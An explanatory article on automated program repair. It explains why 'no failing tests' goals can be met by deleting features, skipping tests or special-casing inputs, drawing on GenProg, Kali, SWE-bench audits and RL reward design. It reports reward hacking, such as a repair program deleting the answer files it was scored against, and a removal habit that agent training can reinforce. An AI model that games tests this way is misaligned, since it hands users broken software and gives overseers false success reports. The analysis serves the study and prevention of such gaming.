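# Why a goal of "no errors" can be met by deletion, and how far a preference for small edits prevents it

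## What counts as repairing a program?

Program repair means changing a faulty program to remove the fault while preserving everything else the program does. Programmers have always done this by hand, but since the late 2000s researchers have also built software that attempts it, and language models now do a growing share. Anyone who delegates a repair to a person or a machine has to specify when it is done, and the usual criterion is no failing tests, no errors or no crashes. This is a defect-free goal, meaning that it requires only the absence of something bad. A repairer can meet it by fixing the faulty feature, but also by deleting the feature or the test that exposed the fault.

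A very small program is enough to show the problem. Suppose a shop's checkout contains this Python function:

```python
RATES = {"HALF": 0.5}

def total(prices, code=None):
    t = sum(prices)
    if code is not None:
        t = t * (1 - RATES[code])
    return t
```

The function adds up the prices in a basket. If the customer has entered a discount code, it looks up the discount rate in the table `RATES` and subtracts that share of the total. A basket with items priced at 10 and 20 costs 30 without a code and 15 with the code `HALF`. The shop wants the function to ignore unknown codes, but they crash it. As the Python Wiki explains, looking up a missing key with square brackets raises a `KeyError` exception, whereas the `get` method returns a default value the programmer chooses.

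A test is a few lines of code that run part of a program on a chosen input and compare the result with the answer a programmer expects. All of a program's tests together make up its test suite. The shop has two:

- Test 1: `total([10, 20]) == 30`
- Test 2: `total([10, 20], "OLD") == 30`

Test 1 passes. Test 2 fails because the shop has withdrawn the code OLD from the table. (In the manual for Python's built-in testing module, *unittest*, a wrong answer is a failure and any other exception is an error, so Test 2 technically ends in an error, but the difference rarely matters for repair.) Neither test uses a code that works.

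### How machines propose repairs and check them

A patch is a proposed change to a program's files. Programmers usually read it as a diff, the list of lines that the change removes and adds.

The first automatic repairers were search programs. *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation* (2026) divides their work into three phases. The program first locates the fault by picking out suspicious pieces of code. It then alters those pieces to generate candidate patches. Finally, it runs the test suite on every candidate and discards those that fail. In the discount function, the search would probably locate the fault at the line with the lookup, which Test 2 reaches and Test 1 does not.

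GenProg, which repairs C programs, is the best-known early case. Its creators look back on it in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). GenProg randomly mutated and recombined variants of a faulty program, scored each variant by the tests it passed, kept the high scorers and stopped when one passed every test. Passing the tests was its only criterion for a correct program. Its creators say this was controversial at the time, but it let GenProg work on ordinary software, which almost never has a formal specification. Tests are still the standard guide in the field.

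A coding agent works more like a programmer. It is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands over many steps to finish a software task. In the usual routine, as *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the agent explores the project, edits code, runs tests, and submits a final patch. The patch is then judged using held-out tests, which the repairer never sees and which are used only to judge the result.

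The same verdict can train the agent. In reinforcement learning a model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a number, the reward, and training makes the higher-earning kinds of attempt more likely. For software tasks the reward usually comes from test results. Write *o<sub>i</sub>* for the result of test *i*, with 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else. With *m* tests, the rule that Xu and colleagues call the standard recipe is a product:

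$$R = o_1 \times o_2 \times \dots \times o_m$$

One failing test makes the whole reward 0. *SWE-World* (2026), which has a language model simulate the test run, uses the same rule and treats a test that errors as a failed test.

A softer rule is the pass rate, the share of tests that pass. The untouched discount function would score 0 under the product but one half under the pass rate. Untouched code in a real project would score even higher, since most of its tests already pass. Xu and colleagues found that training on the pass rate soon collapsed. They point out that under this rule the penalty for breaking something can outweigh the gain from fixing the fault, which teaches an agent to leave the code alone.

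Training needs so many of these tests that nobody writes them specially for it. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that takes them from pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to a shared project. The pipeline separates the code fix in each merged pull request from the tests it adds or changes, and restores the project to its state before the fix. It then builds a script whose pass or fail serves as the reward. With the new tests in place, the script must fail on the faulty version and pass once the human fix is applied.

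This guarantees that the script can tell those two versions apart but, as the Qwen Team acknowledge, not that the tests match the task description. A wrong patch may pass (a false positive), or a correct one may fail (a false negative). The team treat reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the task's author did not intend, as a special case of the false positive.

### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

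Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) made this arrangement familiar with *SWE-bench*, a benchmark built from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They began with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that developers had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that touched the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and kept only the tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294.

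Each task carries two lists of tests:

- A **fail-to-pass test** fails before the repair and must pass after it. It checks that the fault has gone.
- A **pass-to-pass test** passes before the repair and must still pass after it. It checks that the repair has not broken something else.

In the discount example, Test 2 is fail-to-pass and Test 1 is pass-to-pass. A typical SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so most of the tests check behaviour that already worked. The model receives the issue report and the project's code but not the tests. Its patch resolves the task only if every test of both kinds passes.

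The pass-to-pass list is meant to stop a repairer from fixing a feature by removing it, but it can only protect behaviour that some test exercises. In the discount example, no test exercises a working discount.

### Five ways to be rid of the failing test

Suppose the shop asks for a version with no failing tests. Five repairers might send back the following.

**The correct fix** changes the lookup to `RATES.get(code, 0)`. An unknown code now takes nothing off, and known codes work as before.

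The **disabled branch** patch changes the line `if code is not None:` to `if False:`, so the discount line stays in the file but never runs. This is a removal patch, one that meets the goal by deleting, disabling or skipping functionality. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) presents Kali, a repair program built only to remove functionality. One of the few edits Kali can make is to force a condition to be always true or always false.

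**The special case** extends the condition to `if code is not None and code != "OLD":`. This is called special-casing because the function now checks for the exact input in Test 2 and avoids the crash for that input only.

**The skipped test** leaves the function unchanged and puts a skip marker above Test 2. *How to use skip and xfail*, a page in the manual for the widely used Python testing tool pytest, describes such markers as a way of "keeping the test suite green". They have legitimate uses, such as skipping a Windows-only test on other systems. Here, adding one is test tampering, which means deleting, skipping, weakening or rewriting a test so that it no longer reports a fault.

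**The full rewrite** replaces the body of the function and adds a check that nobody asked for:

```python
def total(prices, code=None):
    if prices is None:
        raise ValueError("prices is required")
    subtotal = sum(prices)
    discount = 0
    if code in RATES:
        discount = RATES[code]
    return subtotal * (1 - discount)
```

The repair works, but it replaces four lines with seven where changing one would have been enough, and a colleague has to read all of them. A working repair that changes more code than the fault requires is over-editing.

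With any of the five, the shop has no failing test. The next two customers each bring a basket of 10 and 20. One enters the valid code HALF, and the other enters GONE, another unknown code, which appears in no test.

| Version | Failing tests | Customer with HALF pays | Customer with GONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Test 2 | 15 | crash |
| Correct fix | none | 15 | pays 30 |
| Disabled branch | none | **30** | pays 30 |
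| Special case | none | 15 | **crash** |
| Skipped test | none | 15 | **crash** |
| Full rewrite | none | 15 | pays 30 |

With the branch disabled, the checkout handles every unknown code as the shop wanted, but customers with a valid code pay double and no error message appears. The special case and the skipped test keep the discount but leave the real fault in place, so the next unknown code crashes the checkout again. If the test is skipped, the code OLD also still crashes it.

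SWE-bench's rule would catch only one of the three bad responses, the skipped test. Jimenez and colleagues count a listed test as failed if it is missing from the results or has any status other than a pass, so skipping or deleting Test 2 gains nothing. The skipped test meets the goal of "no failing tests" but not "every test passes". The disabled branch and the special case meet both goals, and would earn full marks under the all-or-nothing reward.

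### Plausible and correct patches

Qi and colleagues distinguish plausible patches from correct ones, which earlier work on repair had often conflated. With a plausible patch, the program passes every available test, whether or not it is correct. A correct patch removes the fault and keeps the behaviour that the program's developers want. Of the five responses, four are plausible and two are correct.

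Researchers usually judge what a program's makers wanted by the human developer's own fix. *ComPass* (2026) uses the common definition, under which a plausible patch is correct if it is semantically equivalent to the developer's fix, meaning that it behaves the same way, and overfitting if it is not. Le Goues and colleagues think this is probably too strict, since any fault has endless possible fixes and experienced developers repair the same fault differently. They are more certain about why a plausible patch can be incorrect. A test suite is a partial specification, so one can always construct a program that satisfies it but violates a requirement that nobody wrote down.

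Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured how often plausible patches, those that pass the benchmark's tests, are wrong. They studied three repair tools on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had screened for quality. The benchmark ran only the test files that the original pull request had modified. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the plausible patches failed. They then had a language model write new tests to distinguish each patch from the human fix, and these exposed a difference in behaviour in 29.6% of the plausible patches. Because a difference is not necessarily a mistake, they inspected 77 of the divergent patches by hand. They judged 28.6% of those certainly wrong, and from this estimated that about 11% of all plausible patches were incorrect.

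One of their cases resembles the disabled branch. SymPy, a mathematics library, raised an error when a user tried to create a point in the plane with automatic evaluation switched off. The error message reported imaginary coordinates, although there were none. The human fix corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The patch from a tool called CodeStory left the faulty check unchanged but ran it only when evaluation was on. The error disappeared and the benchmark's tests passed, but with evaluation off, SymPy now accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates.

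Tests can also reject correct repairs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or task description in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected working fixes. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the solutions in training. It stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

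OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Some have tests with low coverage, which check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, while an automated review put the figure at 4.1%.

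The tests in the discount example also have low coverage. A third test, `total([10, 20], "HALF") == 15`, would pass on the original function, so it would join the pass-to-pass list and catch the disabled branch. The special case would still pass. Catching it requires a test with a second unknown code, and the repairer must not be able to see that test, or it will simply add another `and` to the condition.

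## Why can a goal of "no errors" be met by removing things?

The five responses to the shop are invented, but repair programs have produced patches much like the bad ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who breed programs or simulated creatures, keeping whichever score best. Several concern program repair.

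MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair bypassed the sorting code and always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order.

In another experiment, text files held the correct outputs, and a candidate program scored higher the closer its own output came to them. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was clearly still broken. Lehman and colleagues explain that one candidate had deleted the files when it ran. With the files gone, the scoring code gave every candidate full marks. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk by one of GenProg's creators, also attributes a similar case to GenProg.

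Both patches met the goal as the researchers had written it, the sorting patch by removing the thing under test and the other by removing the standard it was judged against.

### Vacuous truth

Write *T* for the set of tests and *P* for the program. "No failing tests" then means:

$$\text{for every test } t \text{ in } T,\ P \text{ passes } t$$

The claim that program *P* passes every test in *T* is false only if *P* fails some test in *T*. If *T* is empty, there is no such test, so the claim is true of any program. Logicians call such a claim vacuously true. The all-or-nothing reward, which multiplies the test results together, has the same problem. A product with no factors equals 1, so with no tests every program gets the full reward unless someone has written a special check for that case.

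The empty list passes for the same reason, although here GenProg left the tests alone and gave them no numbers to compare. A list is in order if no number in it is greater than the next. An empty list has no neighbouring pairs, so none can be in the wrong order.

The argument also extends to the program as a whole. Suppose that every fault belongs to some component, such as a line, a function or a file, and write *f*(*c*) for the number of faults in component *c*. A program built from the set of components *C* then has this many faults:

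$$F(C) = \sum_{c \in C} f(c)$$

No term in the sum is negative, so deleting a component never raises the total, and the empty program has a total of zero. No program can do better. A perfectly repaired program also scores zero, so the goal gives no reason to prefer it. (The same is true of a database with contradictory records, since deleting every record removes every contradiction.)

The sum is a simplification because real components depend on one another. If someone deletes the table `RATES` but keeps the function `total`, the valid code HALF starts to crash as well, so a partial deletion can add a fault. The empty program is still free of faults because nothing is left in it to depend on anything. The argument fails when a fault belongs to no component, as with a missing feature. If the shop counts "valid codes give no discount" as a fault, the empty program has that fault.

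### Safety and liveness

Researchers who prove things about programs have long distinguished safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact.

They describe a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, σ = *s*<sub>0</sub> *s*<sub>1</sub> *s*<sub>2</sub> …, in which a program that finishes repeats its final state forever. A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its runs are in the set. Write σ<sub>*i*</sub> for the first *i* states of σ. Then *P* is a safety property if every run outside it has gone irreparably wrong by some definite point:

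$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an } i \text{ such that } \sigma_i\beta \notin P \text{ for every continuation } \beta$$

*P* is a liveness property if no beginning is ever beyond rescue:

$$\text{for every finite beginning } \alpha \text{ there is a continuation } \beta \text{ with } \alpha\beta \in P$$

"The checkout never crashes" is a safety property, because nothing that happens later can undo a crash. "Every customer who submits a basket eventually gets a total" is a liveness property, because the total may still come however long the customer has waited. Alpern and Schneider point out that a safety property can never require something to happen eventually.

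A program can satisfy almost any safety property by doing nothing. Suppose a program stays in its starting state *s*<sub>0</sub> forever, and at least one run from *s*<sub>0</sub> satisfies a safety property *P*. Suppose also that repeating a state a finite number of times never makes a run that satisfies *P* violate it. A run could then wait in *s*<sub>0</sub> for any finite number of steps and still satisfy *P* by continuing as the good run does. If waiting forever violated *P*, the definition of a safety property would require a finite point after which no continuation could satisfy *P*. There is no such point, so waiting forever satisfies *P*.

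The assumption about pauses excludes some safety properties. Alpern and Schneider class as a safety property the requirement that a variable have a different value in any two successive states, which a program violates as soon as its state stops changing. Deadlines are a more common exception. "The checkout answers within ten seconds" is technically a safety property, since a violation occurs at a definite moment, but a program that only waits will violate it when the time runs out. A test with a time limit can therefore require an answer.

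"Doing nothing" here also has to include never finishing, because a sorting program that stops at once and returns its input unsorted has given a wrong answer, while one that never returns has not. Lehman and colleagues report that in a project that limited candidates' processor time to stop runaway computations, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses no processor time.

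Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. So anything the shop wants from its checkout can be stated as some things that must not happen and some that must. A defect-free goal states only what must not happen, and adding more prohibitions only partly fixes this. "No customer with a valid code pays full price" would rule out the disabled branch, but a checkout that never completes a sale would still satisfy it.

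### Checking for vacuity

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a system meets a written specification. They have a standard check for vacuous passes, where a specification holds only because nothing triggers it. In *Vacuity in Testing*, Ball and Kupferman give the example of a requirement that every request is eventually followed by a grant. A system that never sends a request satisfies it. They cite an earlier hardware team that found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. Each vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

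The check makes the specification harder to satisfy and tests the system again. In the example, it replaces "a grant" with an event that can never happen. Only a system without requests can satisfy the new requirement, so if the system still passes, grants had nothing to do with the original pass. Certora, which makes a verification tool for blockchain programs, builds a simple version of this check into its product. The tool adds `assert false`, a claim that always fails, to the end of each rule in a specification. If a rule still passes, no input reaches its end.

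The same trick works on "every test passes". Replacing "passes" with "does the impossible" gives a statement that is true only if there are no tests. So a basic vacuity check for a test suite is to count the tests that ran. This would expose an emptied suite but not GenProg's sorting patch, since the sorting tests did run. Catching that patch requires checking, inside the test, that neighbouring numbers were actually compared, which never happens with an empty list. A stronger test would be better still. The sorting specification that Ball and Kupferman use also requires the output to be a permutation of the input (the same numbers in some order), which an empty list fails whenever there was something to sort.

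Vacuity checking has a counterpart that alters the system instead of the specification. If the altered system still satisfies the specification, the specification does not cover the part that changed. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* describes a method that automatically detects both vacuous proofs and code that the specification leaves unconstrained, and reports experiments on a large body of code in Dafny, a language designed for proving programs correct. A programmer could either specify the unconstrained code or remove it, and a repairer whose goal is "no errors" could also remove it.

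### When removal fails

A test that requires a particular output prevents a repairer from just deleting the code that produces it. Test 1 expects a total of 30 for a basket of 10 and 20, so a repair that deletes the sum will fail. But Test 2 also expects 30, so a function containing only `return 30` passes both tests. Testing a second basket with a different total would rule out that function.

Removal therefore succeeds only if the wanted behaviour is untested or the repairer can change the tests or anything they rely on, such as a file of answers. Weimer gives an example from GenProg's early days. Nullhttpd, a small web server, had a security hole in how it handled POST, the command a browser uses to send data to a server. The researchers supplied five tests, and GenProg closed the hole by removing POST. When they added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

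A fault in the software that runs the tests can have the same effect as a missing test. In work on the programming language PHP, two pieces of test software gave different meanings to the number a program returns when it ends. As a result, a crash counted as a pass, and GenProg's repair was a program that always crashed. Weimer suggests asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass a given test. At least one of these would pass a test that checks only that the program finishes within ten seconds, or only that its output lacks a certain error message.

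In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) measured how much working code someone could delete without failing a test in 21 open-source Java projects. They emptied methods (Java's name for functions) that the tests ran, one at a time, and ran the tests again. Where a method had to return something, they substituted fixed values, such as 0 and then 1 for a whole number. They called a method pseudo-tested if no test failed on any version. Of the 28,808 methods they analysed, 2,540 (9%) were pseudo-tested, and the share ranged from 1% to 46% between projects.

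One of their cases closely resembles the deleted answer files. The Apache Commons IO library has a class that sends the same data to two output streams. Its test wrote some data and checked that the two streams had equal contents. When the code that did the writing was removed, both streams were empty and therefore equal, so the test passed. The researchers proposed comparing each stream with a third that held the right data, and the project accepted the change.

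Tests can fail to detect the deletion of a single statement even when they would detect the deletion of the whole method. In *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness*, Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2024) deleted single statements in 27 Java projects and found 722 whose deletion made no test fail. Almost half of these (48%) were in methods whose complete removal would have made a test fail. One deleted statement raised an error on malformed input. Its test supplied malformed input and, if an error was raised, checked that it was the right kind. Without the statement, no error was raised, so the check never ran and the test passed.

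Nine per cent is a low estimate of what a repairer could delete, since the study left out code that no test runs. By its figures, the tests ran only about 53% of the methods in the projects, excluding a very large software kit for Amazon's cloud. But much of the unprotected code may not be very important. When Vera-Pérez and colleagues went through 101 pseudo-tested methods with the developers of three projects, the developers thought only 30 were worth the effort of testing better.

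### Why search and training find removals

Even when removing something would meet the goal, a repairer may not find that solution. But Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole in a score is often simpler than achieving what the experimenter wanted, and the way repair programs search shows why.

GenProg and similar programs delete, copy and reorder statements that are already in the code. A program with *n* statements offers *n* single deletions but roughly *n*<sup>2</sup> ways to copy one statement to another place. If a search is equally likely to delete or copy, it is about *n* times as likely to try any particular deletion as any particular copy. In the discount function, moving `return t` above the line `if code is not None:` disables the discount in one step and passes both tests. Deleting, copying and reordering these statements cannot produce the correct fix, because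 the function contains neither `get` nor any check that a code is in the table. A deletion needs no extra code, but GenProg's other repairs depend on the necessary code already being somewhere in the program, as Le Goues and colleagues explain.

A repair program can also disable the discount in many ways, such as forcing the condition to be false, deleting the branch, returning early or returning `sum(prices)` directly. It can do this without understanding the fault, because it only needs to know where the crash occurs, which it has already found when locating the fault. Writing the correct fix requires knowing that the shop wants to ignore unknown codes rather than, say, reject the order.

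Reinforcement learning can favour removals too, since a removal that passes the tests gets the same reward as a real fix. Suppose a model attempts the discount task 100 times, and it fixes the code correctly in 2 attempts, disables the branch in 6 and fails in 92. Six of the eight rewarded attempts then reinforce disabling the branch. On a task where a real fix is too hard for the model, removals might be the only attempts rewarded. The habit of removing things also transfers easily to other tasks, whereas the details of one fix are usually of little use elsewhere.

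A language model, however, does not start from random edits. It has learned from a great deal of code written by people, who mostly repair features instead of deleting them, so removals may be rare among its early attempts. Training cannot reinforce an edit the model never makes. If the shop's test suite included a basket with the code HALF, the six disabled branches would get no reward, and training would reinforce only the two correct fixes.

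## How often did early repair programs delete code, and when were they right to?

In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported that the repair program GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs, for 8 dollars each, in open-source C programs such as PHP, Python and the file compressor gzip. Three years later Qi and colleagues ran the patches again and found that GenProg had correctly fixed only two of the bugs. Most of its patches failed the tests, and nearly all of those that passed did so by deleting functionality.

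### How GenProg searched

*GenProg*, by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a repair program that first records which statements each test runs, then uses this to decide where to make changes. It gives a weight of 1 to a statement that only the failing test runs. If a passing test also runs the statement, the weight is 0.01 or 0, depending on the settings. The program never changes a statement that the failing test does not reach.

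The higher a statement's weight, the likelier GenProg is to mutate it. A mutation deletes the statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps it with another statement, each with equal probability. The other statement can come from anywhere in the program. GenProg also combines variants by joining the first part of one to the second part of another. It then scores every variant on the tests:

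$$\text{score} = (\text{old passes kept}) + 10 \times (\text{old failures now passed})$$

GenProg's search keeps 40 variants of a program at a time and runs for up to ten generations. The first variant to pass every test usually contains at least ten times as many changes as necessary, so GenProg discards the changes that don't affect the test results. The final patches averaged 5.1 lines.

GenProg handles only C, but the same steps can be applied to the discount function. Only Test 2 reaches the line that subtracts the discount, so that line alone has full weight, and a third of the mutations made there will delete it. The original function scores 1. Without the discount line, it passes both tests and scores the maximum of 11, so the search ends.

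GenProg's weights are meant to steer changes away from working code. But if no passing test uses a feature, its code gets the same weight as the fault, because only the failing test reaches either. Adding the test with the code HALF would lower the weight of the discount line to 0.01 or 0. With that test, deleting the line would score 11 out of a possible 12, so the search would continue. The deletion would still score far above the original function, which would get 2.

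### Running the patches again

Qi and colleagues examined patches from GenProg and two related programs, RSRepair and AE. RSRepair uses GenProg's mutations but searches at random, and AE tries single edits systematically. They ran each patched program on the test inputs and compared its output with the correct output. For RSRepair, they used only the first five patches per bug. They also ran Kali, their removal-only program, for comparison.

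| Program | Its makers' count of fixed bugs | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | | 27 | 3 | all |

Of the 414 patches the GenProg team had published, 304 gave a wrong output on at least one of the inputs that GenProg had used to accept them. Many of the test scripts checked only the program's exit code, not its output. The exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, and 0 conventionally means success.

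For libtiff, a library that handles image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts passed any patched program that ended normally, whatever image it produced. Of GenProg's 155 libtiff patches, 137 were not plausible. The script that ran PHP's tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version, so a bad patch could break the script that tested it. Some crashes also counted as passes, as with the always-crashing repair that Weimer described. Of GenProg's 196 PHP patches, 29 were plausible.

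The libtiff scripts seem to have come from libtiff's own developers, not the GenProg team. The benchmark's website, *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, acknowledges that some of the test suites, including libtiff's, are too weak to support strong claims about correctness.

Qi and colleagues then judged by hand whether each plausible patch was correct. For every patch they rejected, they had a test that exposed the mistake. They judged only five of GenProg's 414 patches correct, and these fixed two bugs.

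They also looked for patches that were equivalent to deleting one statement or block, or to inserting a single `return` or `exit`. An inserted `return` counts because nothing after it runs, so the lines added and removed in a diff don't reliably show whether a patch removes functionality. The GenProg team classified the final patches for 16 earlier bugs by their edits, and found that seven inserted code, seven deleted it and two did both. Qi and colleagues examined the patches for the 11 bugs in the first two GenProg papers and judged that nine simply removed functionality, some by adding a `return` or an `exit`.

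### What the deletions removed

Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature and no other test used it, as in the discount example. Deleting code made that test pass but damaged or removed the feature. For example, a patched version of gzip could no longer decompress ordinary files, and a patched version of PHP could not set the elements of some arrays to whole numbers.

Other patches deleted safety checks. Libtiff had a check against integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for the space that stores it. The check was faulty and sometimes rejected valid input. The generated patches removed it, which reopened a security hole from an earlier version of libtiff. A remote attacker could use that hole to run code on the machine. In the compiler fbc, the patches removed an overcautious check that prevented a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of the memory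 set aside for some data. Both programs had a test in which the check blocked something it should have allowed, but neither had a test in which it blocked something dangerous.

### Better tests stopped the deletions but produced no fixes

Better tests eliminated GenProg's incorrect patches but did not lead it to correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the faulty scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg on each bug for which it had produced an incorrect patch. It found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added another test for each of those two bugs, GenProg found no patches.

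They suggest two explanations. The first is that GenProg may have had no correct patch to find, because it only reuses existing statements. A study they cite found that programmers' changes could be assembled from existing lines in only 3% to 17% of cases. A later repair program, SPR, could in principle express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could express only three of those patches.

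The other explanation is that the score gave the search little guidance. Most of the bugs had a single failing test, so a variant halfway to a fix scored no better than the original program. The RSRepair paper had reported that random search found patches faster than GenProg, which fits this explanation.

With stronger tests, therefore, the repair programs produced no patches where they had previously produced wrong ones. This helps anyone who would have installed the wrong patches, but a test suite can only reject bad repairs, and the repair program must still be able to produce a good one.

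### Kali, which can only remove

Since deletion explained most of the plausible patches, Qi and colleagues asked how well a program would do if it could do nothing else. Kali ranks the statements most likely to be involved in a fault and takes the top 500. It then tries three operations in order:

1. It forces the condition of an `if` statement to be always true or always false.
2. It inserts a `return` before a statement. If the function returns a whole number, Kali tries returning 0 and then −1.
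3. It deletes a statement, along with any statements inside it.

On the discount function, Kali would succeed at the first step with the patch that disables the branch. Deleting the discount line would also work, but inserting a `return` there would not, because Test 2 expects 30.

Kali had at most 1,700 candidate patches to try for each bug, while the earlier programs appear to have had tens of thousands. It usually found a patch within tens of minutes. It produced plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for three. None of the other programs did better on either count, so GenProg's more elaborate search gained nothing over plain deletion on these bugs.

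Qi and colleagues do not recommend Kali for fixing bugs, but they think even its wrong patches can help a programmer find the fault. By their classification, 13 of Kali's 24 plausible but incorrect patches changed the same line as the developers' fix.

In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018) used jKali, a Java version of Kali, to detect weak tests. If jKali can satisfy a test suite by removing code, the suite probably checks little of what that code should do. They ran jKali on 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java faults, along with a Java version of GenProg and a program that repairs conditions. The three programs produced 84 plausible patches for 47 of the bugs. The researchers judged 11 correct and 61 incorrect, and could not decide about the other 12. Incorrect plausible patches therefore also occurred outside C and GenProg's benchmark.

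### Removals in everyday projects

The 105 bugs may still give an exaggerated idea of how often deletion can satisfy a test suite. In *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020) studied a much larger and less selective sample of failed builds from open-source Java projects on GitHub. A build is an automatic run in which a server compiles a project and tests it, usually after a programmer submits a change. They ran jKali on the 1,918 builds that they could reproduce and in which exactly one test failed or crashed.

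jKali found a removal patch for 52 of the builds, or 2.7%, whereas Kali had found one for 26% of the C bugs. Ginelli and colleagues suspect that the earlier benchmarks were too small and too selective, and they cite another large experiment in which jKali patched 2.4% of 2,141 bugs. These low rates are consistent with the finding that 95% of GenProg's plausible patches were deletions. In most builds no single removal will satisfy the tests, but a program like GenProg may find no other kind of patch that does.

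Only two of the 52 builds had a correct removal patch. The researchers sorted the rest by what had let a wrong patch pass:

| Why a removal passed | Builds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tests | 24 | A test checked the status code of a web response. jKali stopped the program from setting the request's header, which no test checked. |
| Flaky test | 11 | A test sometimes failed because of a time limit. jKali changed code that the test never ran, and the test happened to pass. |
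| Faulty test | 9 | A programmer made the program trim its output but did not update the test. jKali removed the trimming. |
| Rottening test | 6 | A test checked an item's priority only if the item had one. jKali deleted the line that set the priority. |
| The removal was correct | 2 | A programmer had removed the same assignment. |

A rottening test runs its check only under some condition, so a patch can pass it by making the condition false. Flaky tests pass and fail without any relevant change to the program. In one build, a flaky test passed when jKali forced a condition to be true and also when it forced the condition to be false. Running the failing test several times before accepting a patch would filter out many of the cases caused by flaky tests.

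Fewer than half of the removals passed because the tests were weak in the ordinary sense. In the nine builds with a faulty test, the program was already doing what its developers wanted, and a repair program that made the test pass would have undone their work. More thorough tests elsewhere in the project would not have corrected the wrong expectation in the faulty test.

The developers' own fixes confirm that the tests were often at fault. In 19 of the 52 builds, the developers changed the tests or the test data, which can be a legitimate repair. They rewrote part of the program in eight builds and removed code or reversed an earlier change in another six. In the remaining 19, either the developers had made no relevant change or the researchers could not isolate one.

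jKali found a correct patch for only two of the six builds in which the developers themselves removed something. So even when removal was the right kind of repair, the tests were a poor guide to what should go. Its patches also pointed to the fault less reliably than Kali's had. Of the 14 builds in which the researchers could compare the patch with a developer's change to the program, eight had the two in entirely different places.

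### When deletion is the right repair

Both bugs that GenProg correctly fixed required deleting code. One was in `substr_compare`, a PHP function that compares part of one string with another. An `if` statement capped the number of characters to compare at the number left in the first string, so the function could stop before it reached extra characters in the second. PHP's developers deleted the `if` statement.

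GenProg, RSRepair, AE and Kali all found equivalent patches. Kali's patch, which Ginelli and colleagues reproduce, leaves the code in place but disables it by adding a condition that can never be true. The same kind of edit is wrong in the discount function, where it disables a branch.

The other correct fix was for a "bug" that was really a deliberate change. Python's developers had decided to drop support for two-digit years, and the benchmark listed the version that still had it as faulty. Qi and colleagues found that 36 of the 105 bugs were deliberate changes to a program's behavior.

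In their 2025 retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues also defend deletions that removed more code than the developers' fix. One was in openldap, a server that answers directory queries. An attacker could crash it with a malformed request that triggered a faulty sanity check. The check was inside a loop that processed long request tags, the codes that identify parts of a request. The developers removed the check and kept the loop. GenProg deleted the whole loop, which left the server able to handle only 127 tags. But openldap defines only about 30, so in practice the two versions behave identically.

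The other example did remove a feature that people used. A flaw in PHP's `str_replace` function let an attacker run code by making it replace a single character with a very long string many times. GenProg's patch disabled all single-character replacements, so the function returned the text unchanged.

To find out whether users would notice the patch, the team replayed a day's traffic, about 12,000 requests, to a room-booking website at the University of Virginia. They compared the responses before and after patching, byte for byte. The share that differed was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

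The details in *GenProg* suggest that this result depended partly on the particular website. Its code used `str_replace` 28 times. Eleven of these uses replaced longer strings and still worked after the patch, and many of the others rarely ran or had nothing to replace. But a few cleaned text before it went into a database query, which helps to stop attackers from inserting their own commands. The website stayed safe only because it also used a second cleaning function. On a website without one, the same patch could have created a new security hole while fixing the original one.

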